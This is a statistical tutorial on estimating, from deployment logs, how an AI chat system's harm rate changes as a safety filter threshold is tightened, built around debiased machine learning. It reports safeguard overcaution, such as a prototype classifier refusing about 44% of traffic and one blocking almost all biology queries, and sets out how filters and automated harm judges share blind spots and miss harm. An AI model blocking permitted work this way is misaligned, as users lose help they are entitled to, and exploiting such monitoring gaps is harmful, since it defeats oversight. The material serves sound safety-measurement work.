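# Estimating how harm rates change with a continuous safety setting from deployment logs, using cross-fitted debiased machine learning

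## The question, the data and why a simple comparison misleads

Operators of AI chat systems place filters and refusal rules between the user and the model, and many of these have a number that operators can adjust to make them stricter or more lenient. A classifier might give each prompt a risk score and block every prompt that scores above a threshold. We call such a number a safety setting, t, defined so that larger values are stricter. An operator who is considering changing t will want to know how the harm rate (the share of conversations that end in something harmful) would change. Debiased machine learning is a statistical method that can, under certain conditions, estimate this from logs of past conversations, even though nobody assigned the settings in those logs at random.

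*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a sweep of one safety filter's threshold over sets of test prompts. With stricter thresholds, fewer harmful prompts were answered and more legitimate requests were refused, but the size of the effect depended on the prompts. The filter gave most of AdvBench, a collection of bluntly harmful requests, very high harmfulness scores, so the share answered stayed near zero across a wide range of thresholds. Testing on AdvBench alone would have suggested that the threshold hardly mattered. Operators care about the threshold's effect on the mix of prompts in live traffic. An experiment on that traffic would give the cleanest evidence, but Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW* that experimenting with refusals means deliberately answering risky prompts that the policy would otherwise refuse. The deployment log already exists, so analysing it doesn't require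 answering any more of those prompts.

### What a log row holds

Each conversation is one row with three entries: X, T and Y. The covariates, X, are whatever the log holds about the conversation from before the setting acted: the prompt, a risk score, the account type and the date. T is the setting in force. Y is the harm label, which is 1 if a reviewer or an automated judge found the conversation harmful and 0 if not, so the average of Y over a set of rows is the harm rate of that set. X excludes later information because the setting may have affected it. For example, the length of the model's reply is partly a result of the setting, so comparing only conversations with equally long replies would hide some of the setting's effect on harm.

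Kireyev built rows of this form from two public collections of chatbot conversations to measure whether users leave after a refusal. In one row, the user asks for the synopsis of a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. X is a list of 1,025 numbers. The first 1,024 are an embedding of the prompt's text, and the last is a moderation score, here 0.183. The model refused, so T = 1. The user sent nothing further, so Y = 0. The same prompt appears word for word in ten conversations, and the model refused it nine times and answered it once. Because T in that study is a yes-or-no refusal and Y is continued use, its numbers don't measure harm rates. The same layout works for harm rates if the threshold replaces the refusal and the harm label replaces the next message.

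### The harm curve

A conversation that ran at setting 0.4 and ended harmlessly might have ended badly at 0.2. Statisticians write Y(t) for the outcome a conversation would have had at setting t, and call these values its potential outcomes. Kennedy, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Nonparametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects*, credit this notation to Donald Rubin's 1974 work. Each row of the log records only the potential outcome at the setting actually used. Colangelo and Lee (2021), in *Double Debiased Machine Learning Nonparametric Inference with Continuous Treatments*, write Y(t) = g(t, X, ε), where g may have any shape and ε stands for everything that affects the outcome but is missing from X, such as what the user meant to do with the answer.

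Averaging over all conversations gives the harm curve:

β(t) = E[Y(t)]

β(t) is the harm rate that would result if the operator handled every conversation at setting t. Statisticians call β the average dose-response function. Moving all traffic from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the harm rate by β(0.6) − β(0.4), and the slope of β at t is the rate at which harm changes when the setting moves slightly from t.

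When the conversations at one setting differ in kind from those at another, the harm rate among conversations that ran at t, E[Y | T = t], is not the harm rate we would see if every conversation ran at t. Kennedy and colleagues met this problem in data on 2,976 American hospitals, when they asked whether more nursing hours per patient day lowered a hospital's risk of a penalty for excess readmissions. Hospitals with more nurses were also more often high-technology hospitals with better-off patients, so a raw curve of penalties against nursing hours mixes the effect of nursing with the effects of those other differences.

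### An invented log of 600,000 conversations

The following numbers are invented. An operator runs two settings, one lenient and one strict, and tends to send risky-looking conversations to the strict one. X is a single label, low-risk or high-risk.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk conversations | 490,000, of which 392 harmful (0.08%) | 50,000, of which 10 harmful (0.02%) |
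| High-risk conversations | 10,000, of which 400 harmful (4%) | 50,000, of which 500 harmful (1%) |
| Raw harm rate | 0.158% | 0.51% |
| Harm rate at the overall 90/10 mix | 0.472% | 0.118% |

Within each risk group, the strict setting cuts the harm rate to a quarter of the lenient setting's. Its raw harm rate is still more than three times as high, because high-risk conversations make up half of the strict traffic and 2% of the lenient traffic. Comparing only the raw rates therefore makes strictness seem to cause harm.

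We can correct for this by giving both settings the same mix of conversations. Of all 600,000 conversations, 540,000 (90%) are low-risk and 60,000 (10%) are high-risk. With that mix, the harm rate is 0.9 × 0.08% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.472% at the lenient setting and 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.118% at the strict one. That means 2,832 harmful conversations if all had run at the lenient setting and 708 if all had run at the strict one. The log contains 1,302.

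Weighting rows instead of averaging rates gives the same figure. Five in six high-risk conversations ran at the strict setting, so each of those gets a weight of 1.2. Only 50,000 of the 540,000 low-risk conversations ran at that setting, so each of those gets a weight of 10.8. The weighted count of harmful conversations at the strict setting is then 500 × 1.2 + 10 × 10.8 = 708, or 0.118% of 600,000. Averaging requires the harm rate for each kind of conversation at each setting, while weighting requires how often each kind ran at each setting.

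Statisticians call the reversal Simpson's paradox. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025) cites a famous medical case, a 1986 comparison of kidney-stone treatments. Stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the patient's outcome, and ignoring it led to flawed conclusions about which treatment worked.

Chat logs show the same distortion, in varying amounts. For the open chatbot Koala-13b, Kireyev found that users whose request the model refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users who got an answer. Adjusting for the prompt and its moderation score reduced the gap to 3 points, because refusals were concentrated on risky prompts, whose authors tend to leave early whatever the model does. For GPT-4o-mini on a risky pool of prompts, adjustment changed the estimated effect of refusal on continuing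 from about +2 points to about −5, although the 95% interval for the adjusted estimate runs from −11.5 to +1.8, so the true sign is uncertain. Adjustment changed the estimates far less for the older GPT-4 versions. Because the distortion varies between models, an operator cannot correct the raw comparison by a fixed amount.

### Three conditions

The reweighted rates in the invented log equal β(t) only if the log meets three conditions.

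*Unconfoundedness* means that, among conversations with the same X, the setting is unrelated to how harmful each would have been at any setting. In symbols, Y(t) ⊥ T | X for every t, where ⊥ means "is independent of". In the example, the 10,000 high-risk conversations at the lenient setting and the 50,000 at the strict one must be equally prone to harm on average. That fails if, say, a moderator used information missing from the log to pick out the worst conversations for one of the settings. A slightly weaker version is enough for the harm curve, which Kennedy and colleagues state in terms of averages as E[Y(t) | X, T] = E[Y(t) | X].

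*Overlap* means that every kind of conversation has some chance of running near every setting of interest. Formally, f(t|x) ≥ c > 0, where the treatment density f(t|x) describes how often conversations with covariates x run near t. Colangelo and Lee explain this in terms of matching: for each conversation, there must be enough others with the same X that received setting t. The invented figure of 4% is based entirely on the 10,000 high-risk conversations that ran at the lenient setting. If the operator had run them all at the strict setting instead, the log would contain no data on the largest part of β at the lenient setting. Kennedy and colleagues call overlap a particularly strong assumption for a continuous treatment, which has many more values where data could be missing.

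Finally, *one conversation's setting must not affect the outcome of another*. If this holds, and "setting t" means the same thing throughout the log, then T = t implies Y = Y(t), which statisticians call consistency. Interference between conversations occurs when, for example, a user is blocked and opens a new conversation to rephrase the request. Repeat users are common. In the largest of Kireyev's data sets, 92.9% of conversations came from an internet address with more than one conversation in the set. Kireyev widens the error margins to allow for repeat users, but notes that this does not correct for the interference itself.

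With all three in place, the harm curve follows from things the log contains:

E[Y(t)] = E{ E[Y(t) | X] } = E{ E[Y(t) | X, T = t] } = E{ E[Y | X, T = t] } = E{ γ(t, X) }

The first step only splits the average by kind of conversation. The second follows from unconfoundedness, because among conversations with the same X, those that ran at t are typical. Consistency then lets us replace the potential outcome with the logged one, and overlap ensures that there are rows to compute it from. The resulting outcome model, γ(t, x), is the harm rate at setting t for conversations with covariates x. The 90/10 reweighting averaged γ(t, x) over the X of the whole log.

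A randomised trial can satisfy these conditions by design. In other data, Kennedy and colleagues call them "generally untestable", though a lack of overlap does leave visible gaps in the log. *Sufficient Causal Inference* (2026) identifies the dose-response curve under consistency, positivity (another name for overlap) and adjustment for confounders. *Debiased inference for proximal dose-response function* (2026) states that the causal validity of the methods developed since 2004 depends on there being no unmeasured confounding. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that neither debiased machine learning nor any other estimation framework can replace careful reasoning about such assumptions.

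### Why the reweighting needs prediction models

The example has two settings and two risk groups, which make four cells, each with at least 10,000 conversations. A real log has no such cells. If the setting is continuous, perhaps no conversation ran at exactly 0.43, and if X includes the text of the prompt, hardly any two rows share the same X. Even a short list of covariates can define more cells than there are rows. In a study of 656 households that Ahrens and colleagues revisit, crossing eight control variables would have produced 3,072 separate indicators. Pooling similar rows helps less as the number of covariates grows. In the standard worst case that Schulte and colleagues cite, the error of a prediction from d covariates shrinks like n^(−1/(2+d)) with n rows, so halving the error with ten covariates takes about 4,000 times as much data.

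Analysts therefore fit a model for γ(t, x), or one for the treatment density f(t|x), and use its predictions in place of the cell averages. Errors in the model then carry over into the estimate. Flexible models pull their predictions for small groups towards the overall average to avoid fitting noise, which causes regularisation bias. Suppose such a model predicted 3% instead of 4% for the high-risk, lenient cell of the invented log. The estimate of β at the lenient setting would drop from 0.472% to 0.372%, and a confidence interval that treated the predictions as exact would not reflect this error. Overfitting bias arises when the analyst applies the model to the same rows it was fitted on. The model has partly memorised the outcomes in those rows, so its errors there look smaller than they are and depend on the data used for the final estimate.

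*Double/debiased machine learning for treatment and structural parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2018) introduced debiased machine learning as a general recipe against both. Its ingredients were older, as the version circulated in 2016 explains. In 1959 Jerzy Neyman introduced estimating equations that barely change when an auxiliary quantity is slightly wrong, a property now called Neyman orthogonality. Sample splitting, in which a model never predicts the rows it learned from, goes back in this field at least to Peter Bickel in 1982. The 2018 paper combined the two and let the parts of the sample swap roles so that all the data contribute to the estimate (cross-fitting). It proved that this gives valid confidence intervals with a broad range of machine learning methods, provided that the models are accurate enough. Colangelo and Lee later extended the method to whole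 curves, using a kernel that weights the data towards one setting at a time.

Ahrens and colleagues test the correction in a simulation modelled on data about American retirement savings, with a true effect of about $6,889. They compare three estimates, all using cross-fitting and the same type of prediction model. On average, the estimate from the outcome model alone missed the true effect by $595, the one from inverse weighting by $756, and the debiased one by $47. The debiased estimate's 95% intervals contained the true effect 94.5% of the time, compared with 83% for the outcome model alone and 85% for inverse weighting.

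Adjustment is harder when the confounder has to be read from text. Schulte and colleagues used the language model BERT to turn each of 50,000 film reviews into 768 numbers, then simulated a yes-or-no treatment and an outcome that both depended on whether the review was favourable. The unadjusted comparison was strongly biased, and so was every estimate that used an outcome model alone. Debiased machine learning recovered the true effect when it used linear models, but it stayed biased with random forests or with the lasso, a regression that keeps only a few covariates. They attribute this to the fact that the single coordinates of an embedding have no fixed meaning, so the error of methods that split on one coordinate at a time, or keep only a few, shrinks too slowly as the sample grows. They place boosted trees in the same group. Kireyev's adjustment used boosted trees on prompt embeddings,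 which is a reason to treat the 3 points left for Koala-13b as provisional, although the moderation score in X may have supplied much of the needed information.

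## What a safety setting changes and what the log can show about it

### Score, threshold and strength

The moderation score in Kireyev's data belongs in X because it describes the prompt and the operator cannot change it. The operator sets the threshold that the filter compares the score with, so the threshold belongs in the T column. The score is easy to mistake for the dose because it is continuous and harm tends to rise with it, but a plot of harm against score only compares different prompts.

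The filter blocks a request if its risk score s, which lies between 0 and 1, is at least the threshold c. It blocks more requests when c is lower, so setting t = 1 − c follows the convention that a larger t is stricter.

A threshold acts on a request only through a yes-or-no block. A request that scores 0.7 gets exactly the same treatment at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95, because it passes both. If blocked requests do no harm and users don't react to blocks, then Y(t) for a given conversation has at most one step. It equals 1 as long as the filter lets a harmful answer through, and 0 once c has come down to s. Averaging over all traffic gives

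β(t) = ∫₀^(1−t) m(s) p(s) ds

where p(s) is the density of scores in the traffic and m(s) is the share of requests with score s that would end in harm if the model answered them. The slope of β at t is −m(c) p(c). Moving the threshold therefore changes the harm rate only if requests score close to c and some of them would end in harm.

Other settings control the strength of a graded intervention, such as how much technical detail the model leaves out when a prompt looks risky. Each increase can slightly change the answer to every such prompt, but the log contains each conversation's answer at only one strength. The operator can't use stored scores to determine what the answer would have been at another strength, so even the direct effect requires causal estimation.

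Real products often mix these types. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* tested a tiered filter that passes prompts scoring below 0.3 and blocks those scoring 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the model writes an answer, which the filter blocks if it scores 0.5 or above. A harm curve for any one of these three thresholds is meaningful only once the operator has fixed the other two. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers building on its Gemini models, describes a dial with four positions for each category of harm, from off to "block most". With only four values of T, an analyst can compare the positions directly, without a kernel.

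### What replay recovers

Replay means using stored scores to work out which past requests a different threshold would have blocked. Another invented log contains 100,000 single-request conversations, all run at a threshold of c = 0.8.

| Risk score | Requests | What the filter did | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 99,500 | Passed | 60 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | Passed | 45 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 120 | Blocked | Unknown |
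| 0.9 and above | 80 | Blocked | Unknown |

The block rate was 0.2%. It would have been 0.5% at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.08% at 0.9. The operator can calculate these figures by counting, without a causal model, provided that it stored a score for every request, including those that passed.

Replay also gives the direct harm at stricter thresholds. At 0.6, the filter would have blocked the 300 requests in the second row and prevented their 45 harmful answers, lowering the harm rate from 0.105% to 0.060%.

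The log doesn't show how much harm looser thresholds would have caused. A threshold of 0.9 would have let through the 120 requests in the third row, but the model never answered them, so there were no answers to judge. Anywhere from none to all of the 120 answers might have been harmful, which means the log can only place the harm rate at that threshold between 0.105% and 0.225%.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, so the visible cases are not a random sample. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of medical prognosis, cites papers on the problem from 2017 and 2018. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker may have seen information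 that the record lacks. To get a single answer, it assumes that outcomes are missing at random among cases with the same covariates, and that every kind of case has some chance of a visible outcome (overlap). A fixed threshold of 0.8 violates overlap because it blocks every request that scores 0.8 or more, so none of those requests has a visible outcome.

Analysts can try to fill the gap by extrapolating. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes "reject inference", in which analysts fit a model to the cases that got through and use its predictions for the rest. In the invented log, 15% of the answers to requests scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 were harmful. Loosening the threshold would add 18 harmful answers if the same share applied between 0.8 and 0.9, or 48 if the share rose to 40% with the higher scores, and this log contains no evidence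 favouring either figure.

The operator could instead have the model answer the blocked prompts and judge the answers without delivering them to users. That would supply the missing data on direct harm, but not on what users would have done next.

Even at stricter thresholds, replay assumes that everything except the block stays the same. A blocked user might rephrase the request and succeed, or give up on a conversation that would have turned harmful later. If a third of the 45 users whose harmful answers would be blocked at 0.6 got a harmful answer on a second attempt, the harm rate would be 0.075% instead of 0.060%. Replay is most reliable for the first message of a conversation, because the threshold may already have influenced the later ones.

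The harm curve β(t) includes these reactions, and estimating them requires conversations that ran at different thresholds. Such conversations also supply the missing answers at looser settings. For example, if the operator ran c = 0.9 last spring, the log holds judged answers to requests that scored between 0.8 and 0.9. But last spring's users and prompts may differ from today's, so the comparison requires an adjustment for confounding that replay does not need.

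Replay is also harder when a filter scores the answer as the model generates it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind developed at Anthropic. One of its classifiers scores the answer at every token, the small unit of text that a language model produces at each step, and stops the answer once the score exceeds the threshold. A stricter threshold would have stopped some answers earlier, so someone has to judge the shortened versions before replay can give the harm rate. A looser threshold would have let some stopped answers continue, but the model never generated the remaining text.

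### How developers set and measure thresholds

Developers usually choose a threshold by how much it affects harmless users. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. They kept the combination that caught the most harmful test prompts within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of additional refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The resulting system refused 19 more conversations in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype, designed and tuned mainly to catch harm, had refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

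In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the next generation of this system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated thresholds to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. On production traffic, the refusal rates were lower and differed between designs. The rate was 0.073% for a system with separate classifiers for prompts and answers, like the 2025 one, and 0.038% for a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was 0.036% for a two-stage design in which only the second classifier had the 0.1% calibration. A threshold tuned on a public data set therefore doesn't determine the block rate on an operator's own traffic, so the operator has to measure it there.

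One way to do so is a shadow deployment, in which the new filter scores live traffic and records what it would have blocked, but doesn't block anything. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but that figure is the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, measured on a sample of conversations. A rate of 0.05% per query could mean flags in up to 0.5% of ten-query conversations. The newer system also protects a different model under different rules. Since their version of the older two-classifier design already refused only 0.073%, the new architecture probably explains little of the apparent drop from 0.38%.

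Shadow data make replay possible in both directions, as long as no other filter is blocking the same requests. The model answers every request, so reviewers can judge the answers that the new filter would have stopped. Finding the harm rate requires these judgments because the flag rate only measures how often the filter would block. Scores can also be missing. In the final system, a low-compute first check on the model's internal activations sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needed more compute, and a weighted combination of both scores decided those cases. The other 94.5% of traffic has no second score, so an operator who wanted to replay a more sensitive first check would have to run the second classifier on stored conversations.

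A trial period without blocking, called shadow mode, can also reveal errors that would otherwise affect the log. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker for a production AI agent's output. On the checker's first day in shadow mode, a rule against repetitive boilerplate flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared. The developers corrected the rule that day, and the checker flagged nothing in the following 26 days. If the checker had been blocking output from the start, the error would have recurred daily, and the early rows of the log would have come from a different filter than the later ones.

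### The same threshold on different prompts

The November 2026 sweep in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* measures the contrast between AdvBench and less obvious prompts. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, estimated how likely each prompt was to be harmful. The test set contained 520 prompts from AdvBench and 450 from XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe prompts containing alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts. Jev filtered prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model.

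| | No filter | Block at 0.765 or above | Block at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench prompts answered | 67.1% | about 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | 89.0% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 1.2% | 4.0% | 10.8% |

Between the two thresholds, the answer rate for unsafe XSTest prompts roughly halves, while the number of AdvBench prompts answered changes by about two out of 520. In the slope formula, p(c) is close to zero at both thresholds for AdvBench, whose prompts averaged a score of 0.98. Unsafe XSTest prompts averaged 0.87, and more of them score near the thresholds.

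The sweep could move the threshold in either direction because the experimenters had stored the unfiltered model's responses to all 970 prompts, including those the filter would block. They reconstructed each filter's results from the stored responses and scores. A deployment log does not contain the responses above the threshold.

Thresholds chosen on small samples also transfer poorly to new prompts. The experimenters tuned the threshold on 60% of the prompts to refuse at most 10% of the safe ones, but the filter refused 14% of the safe prompts in the other 40%.

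### The same number after retraining

A threshold keeps the same meaning only while the classifier behind it stays the same. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports that the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, built new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%.

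The announcement doesn't mention a new threshold. If the threshold was 0.5 both before and after the update, T is 0.5 in every row, even though the new classifier blocks about 15 requests for every 100 the old one blocked. A log that spans the update then violates the consistency condition, which requires "setting t" to mean the same thing throughout. An analyst who pools the two periods estimates a mixture of two doses, and any other change in August would either be mistaken for an effect of the classifier or hide one.

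Two classifiers that each block 0.1% of traffic may block different requests and prevent different amounts of harm, so replacing the threshold with the block rate doesn't make their settings comparable. It is safer to treat the classifier version as part of the setting and estimate a separate curve for each version. The operator can run the new classifier on old prompts to get its block rate at any threshold, but the old log lacks answers to the prompts the old classifier blocked.

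This hazard also applies to filters supplied by other companies. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that policies based on the service's scores may need recalibration. The same setting name can also mean different doses in two Google services. In the Gemini API, "block medium and above" refers to the probability that content is unsafe, regardless of severity. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a version whose default method also uses a severity score. A request with a low probability of severe harm could pass the first filter and be blocked by the second.

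The Fable 5 example also shows that a blocked request may still get an answer. When the classifier fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a less capable model, and the outcome is whatever harm Opus 5's answer does. Replaying the log at a stricter threshold would therefore require Opus 5's answers to the requests that it would newly block. Fable 5 handled those requests, so the log doesn't contain Opus 5's answers, and the operator must either generate them or assume that they are harmless.

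### Errors in the harm labels

With millions of conversations, an operator has to rely on an automated judge for most values of Y. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity, r, is the share of harmful conversations that the judge labels harmful, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless ones that it labels harmful. If both are the same at every setting, the judged harm curve is

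β_judged(t) = r β(t) + f (1 − β(t)) = f + (r − f) β(t)

In the previous section's invented log, the true harm rate fell by 75%, from 0.472% at the lenient setting to 0.118% at the strict one. With a judge that has 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the measured rates would be 0.477% and 0.194%, a fall of only 59%. The lenient figure is almost right only because the missed harms and false alarms happen to nearly cancel. At the strict setting, false alarms make up about half of everything the judge flags.

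False positives matter so much because harm is rare. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use this formula at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of the content users see. They point out that when 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all detections false. They therefore tune the labeller mainly to avoid false positives.

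Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

β(t) = (β_judged(t) − f) / (r − f)

At the strict setting this gives (0.194% − 0.1%) / 0.799 = 0.118%. But the false-positive rate f is hard to estimate precisely. If people checked the judge on 10,000 harmless conversations, they would expect about ten false positives, and the 95% interval for f would run from about 0.04% to 0.16%. The corrected harm rate at the strict setting could then lie anywhere from 0.04% to 0.20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals for judged rates corrected with human-labelled data. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and in this example it is about half.

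The correction also needs a reasonably accurate judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small, because the formula divides by that difference. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions in production and found a sensitivity of only about 20%. The judge flagged nothing in one batch. Reweighting zero flags cannot recover the true number of failures, so an operator could learn very little from a harm rate of zero reported by such a judge.

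### Judges that share the filter's errors

If the judge's error rates are the same at every setting, the estimated harm curve is flatter than the true one but slopes in the same direction. The error rates vary with the setting if the judge makes the same mistakes as the filter, because the harmful conversations that remain are the ones the filter missed.

Suppose, for example, that harm in the invented log is either obvious or subtle. At the lenient setting, obvious harm accounts for 0.354% of conversations and subtle harm for 0.118%. At the strict setting, the filter removes all the obvious harm and none of the subtle harm. The judge is also better at detecting obvious harm, catching 95% of the obvious cases but only 35% of the subtle ones. At the lenient setting, its overall sensitivity is still 80%.

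| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 0.472% | 0.118% |
| Judged, with errors unrelated to the setting | 0.477% | 0.194% |
| Judged, sharing the filter's blind spot | 0.477% | 0.141% |
| The same, corrected with r = 80% | 0.472% | 0.052% |

If the operator measured the judge's sensitivity at the lenient setting and used it to correct the harm rate at every setting, strictness would appear to cut harm ninefold, when the true reduction is fourfold. Shared false positives also exaggerate the reduction. If the filter and the judge both flag harmless prompts about poisons, a stricter filter removes those prompts and lowers the judged harm rate without reducing real harm.

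In the extreme case, the same classifier both filters content and determines what counts as harm. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) observes that, in practice, "unsafe" is defined as whatever the deployed classifier flags. By that definition, nothing unsafe gets past the filter, so the measured harm rate is zero however much harm reaches users.

A judge that is a different model from the filter can still make many of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three language models that graded the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. These models were grading against rubrics, so the overlap in safety judgements could be larger or smaller.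 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions, using 71 models from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different developers, so upgrading the judge may not make it more independent of the filter.

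Some errors have the opposite effect. OpenAI notes that its moderation model can flag a refusal that discusses harmful content. A stricter filter produces more refusals and so more of these false alarms. If tightening the filter led to refusals in another 0.4% of conversations and the judge flagged one in ten of them, the judged harm rate would rise by 0.04 percentage points, a third of the true rate at the strict setting. The operator can avoid this by recording refusals as harmless without running the judge, but simple methods don't always identify refusals correctly. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, a keyword search counted a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. Answers to harmful prompts can also be harmless. One of the experimenters read 40 such answers and found that six were safe.

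To correct all these errors, people need to label a random sample of conversations at each setting, including those that both the filter and the judge classified as harmless. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating error rates against ground truth for every pairing of model and judge. This takes considerable work. In the example with the shared blind spot, the judge misses harm in 0.077% of conversations at the strict setting, so people would have to read about 13,000 conversations to find ten missed harms.

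Dobi and colleagues reduce such costs by sampling risky content more often and weighting the results to compensate, which raised the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. They take the risk scores from Pinterest's enforcement models but do not use those models to label the content. The weighting keeps the estimate free of sampling bias even where the scores are wrong. But harm that the filter scores as safe rarely enters the sample, and each case that does carries a large weight, so the estimate is least precise for the harm that a stricter threshold fails to stop.

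## How the estimator works, step by step

Even with accurate harm labels, an operator has to compute β(t) from rows that rarely share a setting or a prompt. In the first section's invented log, averaging the harm rates of each kind of conversation gave the same answer as weighting the rows. With a continuous setting, each of these calculations needs its own prediction model, and errors in that model distort the result. Colangelo and Lee combine the two calculations so that each model largely corrects the other's errors.

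### Outcome prediction and inverse weighting

Outcome prediction starts with an estimate of the outcome model, γ̂ (a hat marks an estimate). For every conversation in the log, whatever setting it ran at, the analyst predicts the harm rate at t, then averages the predictions:

β̂(t) = (1/n) Σ γ̂(t, Xᵢ)

This uses all n rows and gives a stable estimate, but it does not correct errors in the predictions. If γ̂ is 20% too high at t for every kind of conversation, the estimate is also 20% too high.

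Inverse weighting predicts no harm at all. It takes the logged outcomes of conversations that ran near t and gives more weight to the kinds that rarely ran there:

β̂(t) = (1/n) Σ K_h(Tᵢ − t) Yᵢ / f̂(t|Xᵢ)

K_h is the kernel, a function that gives a row less weight the further its setting lies from t. Colangelo and Lee mostly use the Epanechnikov kernel:

K_h(T − t) = (0.75/h) × (1 − ((T − t)/h)²) if |T − t| < h, and 0 otherwise

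With a bandwidth of h = 0.1, the kernel equals 7.5 for a row at exactly t, 5.625 for a row 0.05 away, and zero for any row 0.1 or more away. The next section explains how to choose h.

Dividing by f̂ restores the overall mix of conversations. Because f is a density, f(t|x) = 0.8 means about 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of conversations of kind x ran within 0.1 of t. The kernel averages 5 across that window, so those rows have an average weight of 5/0.8 = 6.25. Since 16% of 6.25 is 1, each kind of conversation has the same total weight as in the log. However, the estimate depends only on rows inside the window. When harm is rare, few of those rows are harmful, and an error in f̂ changes the weight of each one.

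### Combining them

Colangelo and Lee's estimator averages the following quantity, called a moment function, over the log:

ψᵢ(t) = γ̂(t, Xᵢ) + [K_h(Tᵢ − t) / f̂(t|Xᵢ)] × (Yᵢ − γ̂(t, Xᵢ))

The part before the plus sign is the outcome prediction. The part after it is a correction, equal to the prediction error multiplied by the inverse weight. Rows outside the window contribute only their predictions, while those inside also show whether predictions for similar conversations tend to be too high or too low.

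The invented log illustrates the correction. It has only two settings, so the kernel value is 1 for rows that ran at the setting in question and 0 for the rest, and f becomes a probability. As the first section showed, a model that predicts 3% instead of 4% for high-risk conversations at the lenient setting lowers the estimate there from 0.472% to 0.372%. Of the log's 60,000 high-risk conversations, 10,000 ran at the lenient setting, so each of those has a weight of 6. Their outcomes exceed the predictions by 1 percentage point on average, so the correction adds 10,000 × 6 × 0.01 = 600 harmful conversations. Dividing by the log's 600,000 conversations gives 0.1 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 0.472%.

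Now suppose the density model is wrong too, and estimates that one in five high-risk conversations ran at the lenient setting instead of one in six. The weight drops to 5, the correction adds only 500 harmful conversations, and the estimate is 0.455%. If the outcome model had predicted the correct 4%, the prediction errors would average zero, so the wrong weight would not affect the estimate.

With a continuous setting, a single row can contribute a value that is not a possible harm rate. For example, a conversation that ran at a setting 0.05 from t, with γ̂ = 0.01, f̂ = 0.8 and h = 0.1, has a weight of 5.625/0.8 = 7.03. It contributes 0.01 + 7.03 × 0.99 = 6.97 if it was harmful and 0.01 − 7.03 × 0.01 = −0.06 if it was harmless. Only the average over many rows has to be a possible harm rate. If 1% of such conversations are harmful, they contribute 0.01 × 6.97 − 0.99 × 0.06 ≈ 0.01 on average,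 which matches their actual harm rate.

Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou used this moment in 2018 without a theory of its behaviour in large samples. In 2019, Liangjun Su, Takuya Ura and Yichong Zhang studied it in depth for models fitted with the lasso. Colangelo and Lee added cross-fitting and derived conditions under which many other machine learning methods work. *Double Debiased Machine Learning for Mediation Analysis with Continuous Treatments* (Zenati, Abécassis and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to separate a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. An operator might use this to separate the harm that blocking prevents directly from the change in harm that comes through users' reactions.

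### The algorithm

1. Divide the rows at random into L groups of equal size, called folds. Five or ten is typical.
2. For each fold, fit γ̂ and f̂ using only the rows in the other folds.
3. Use those models to compute ψᵢ(t) for every row in the fold left out.
4. Average ψᵢ(t) over all n rows. The result is β̂(t).
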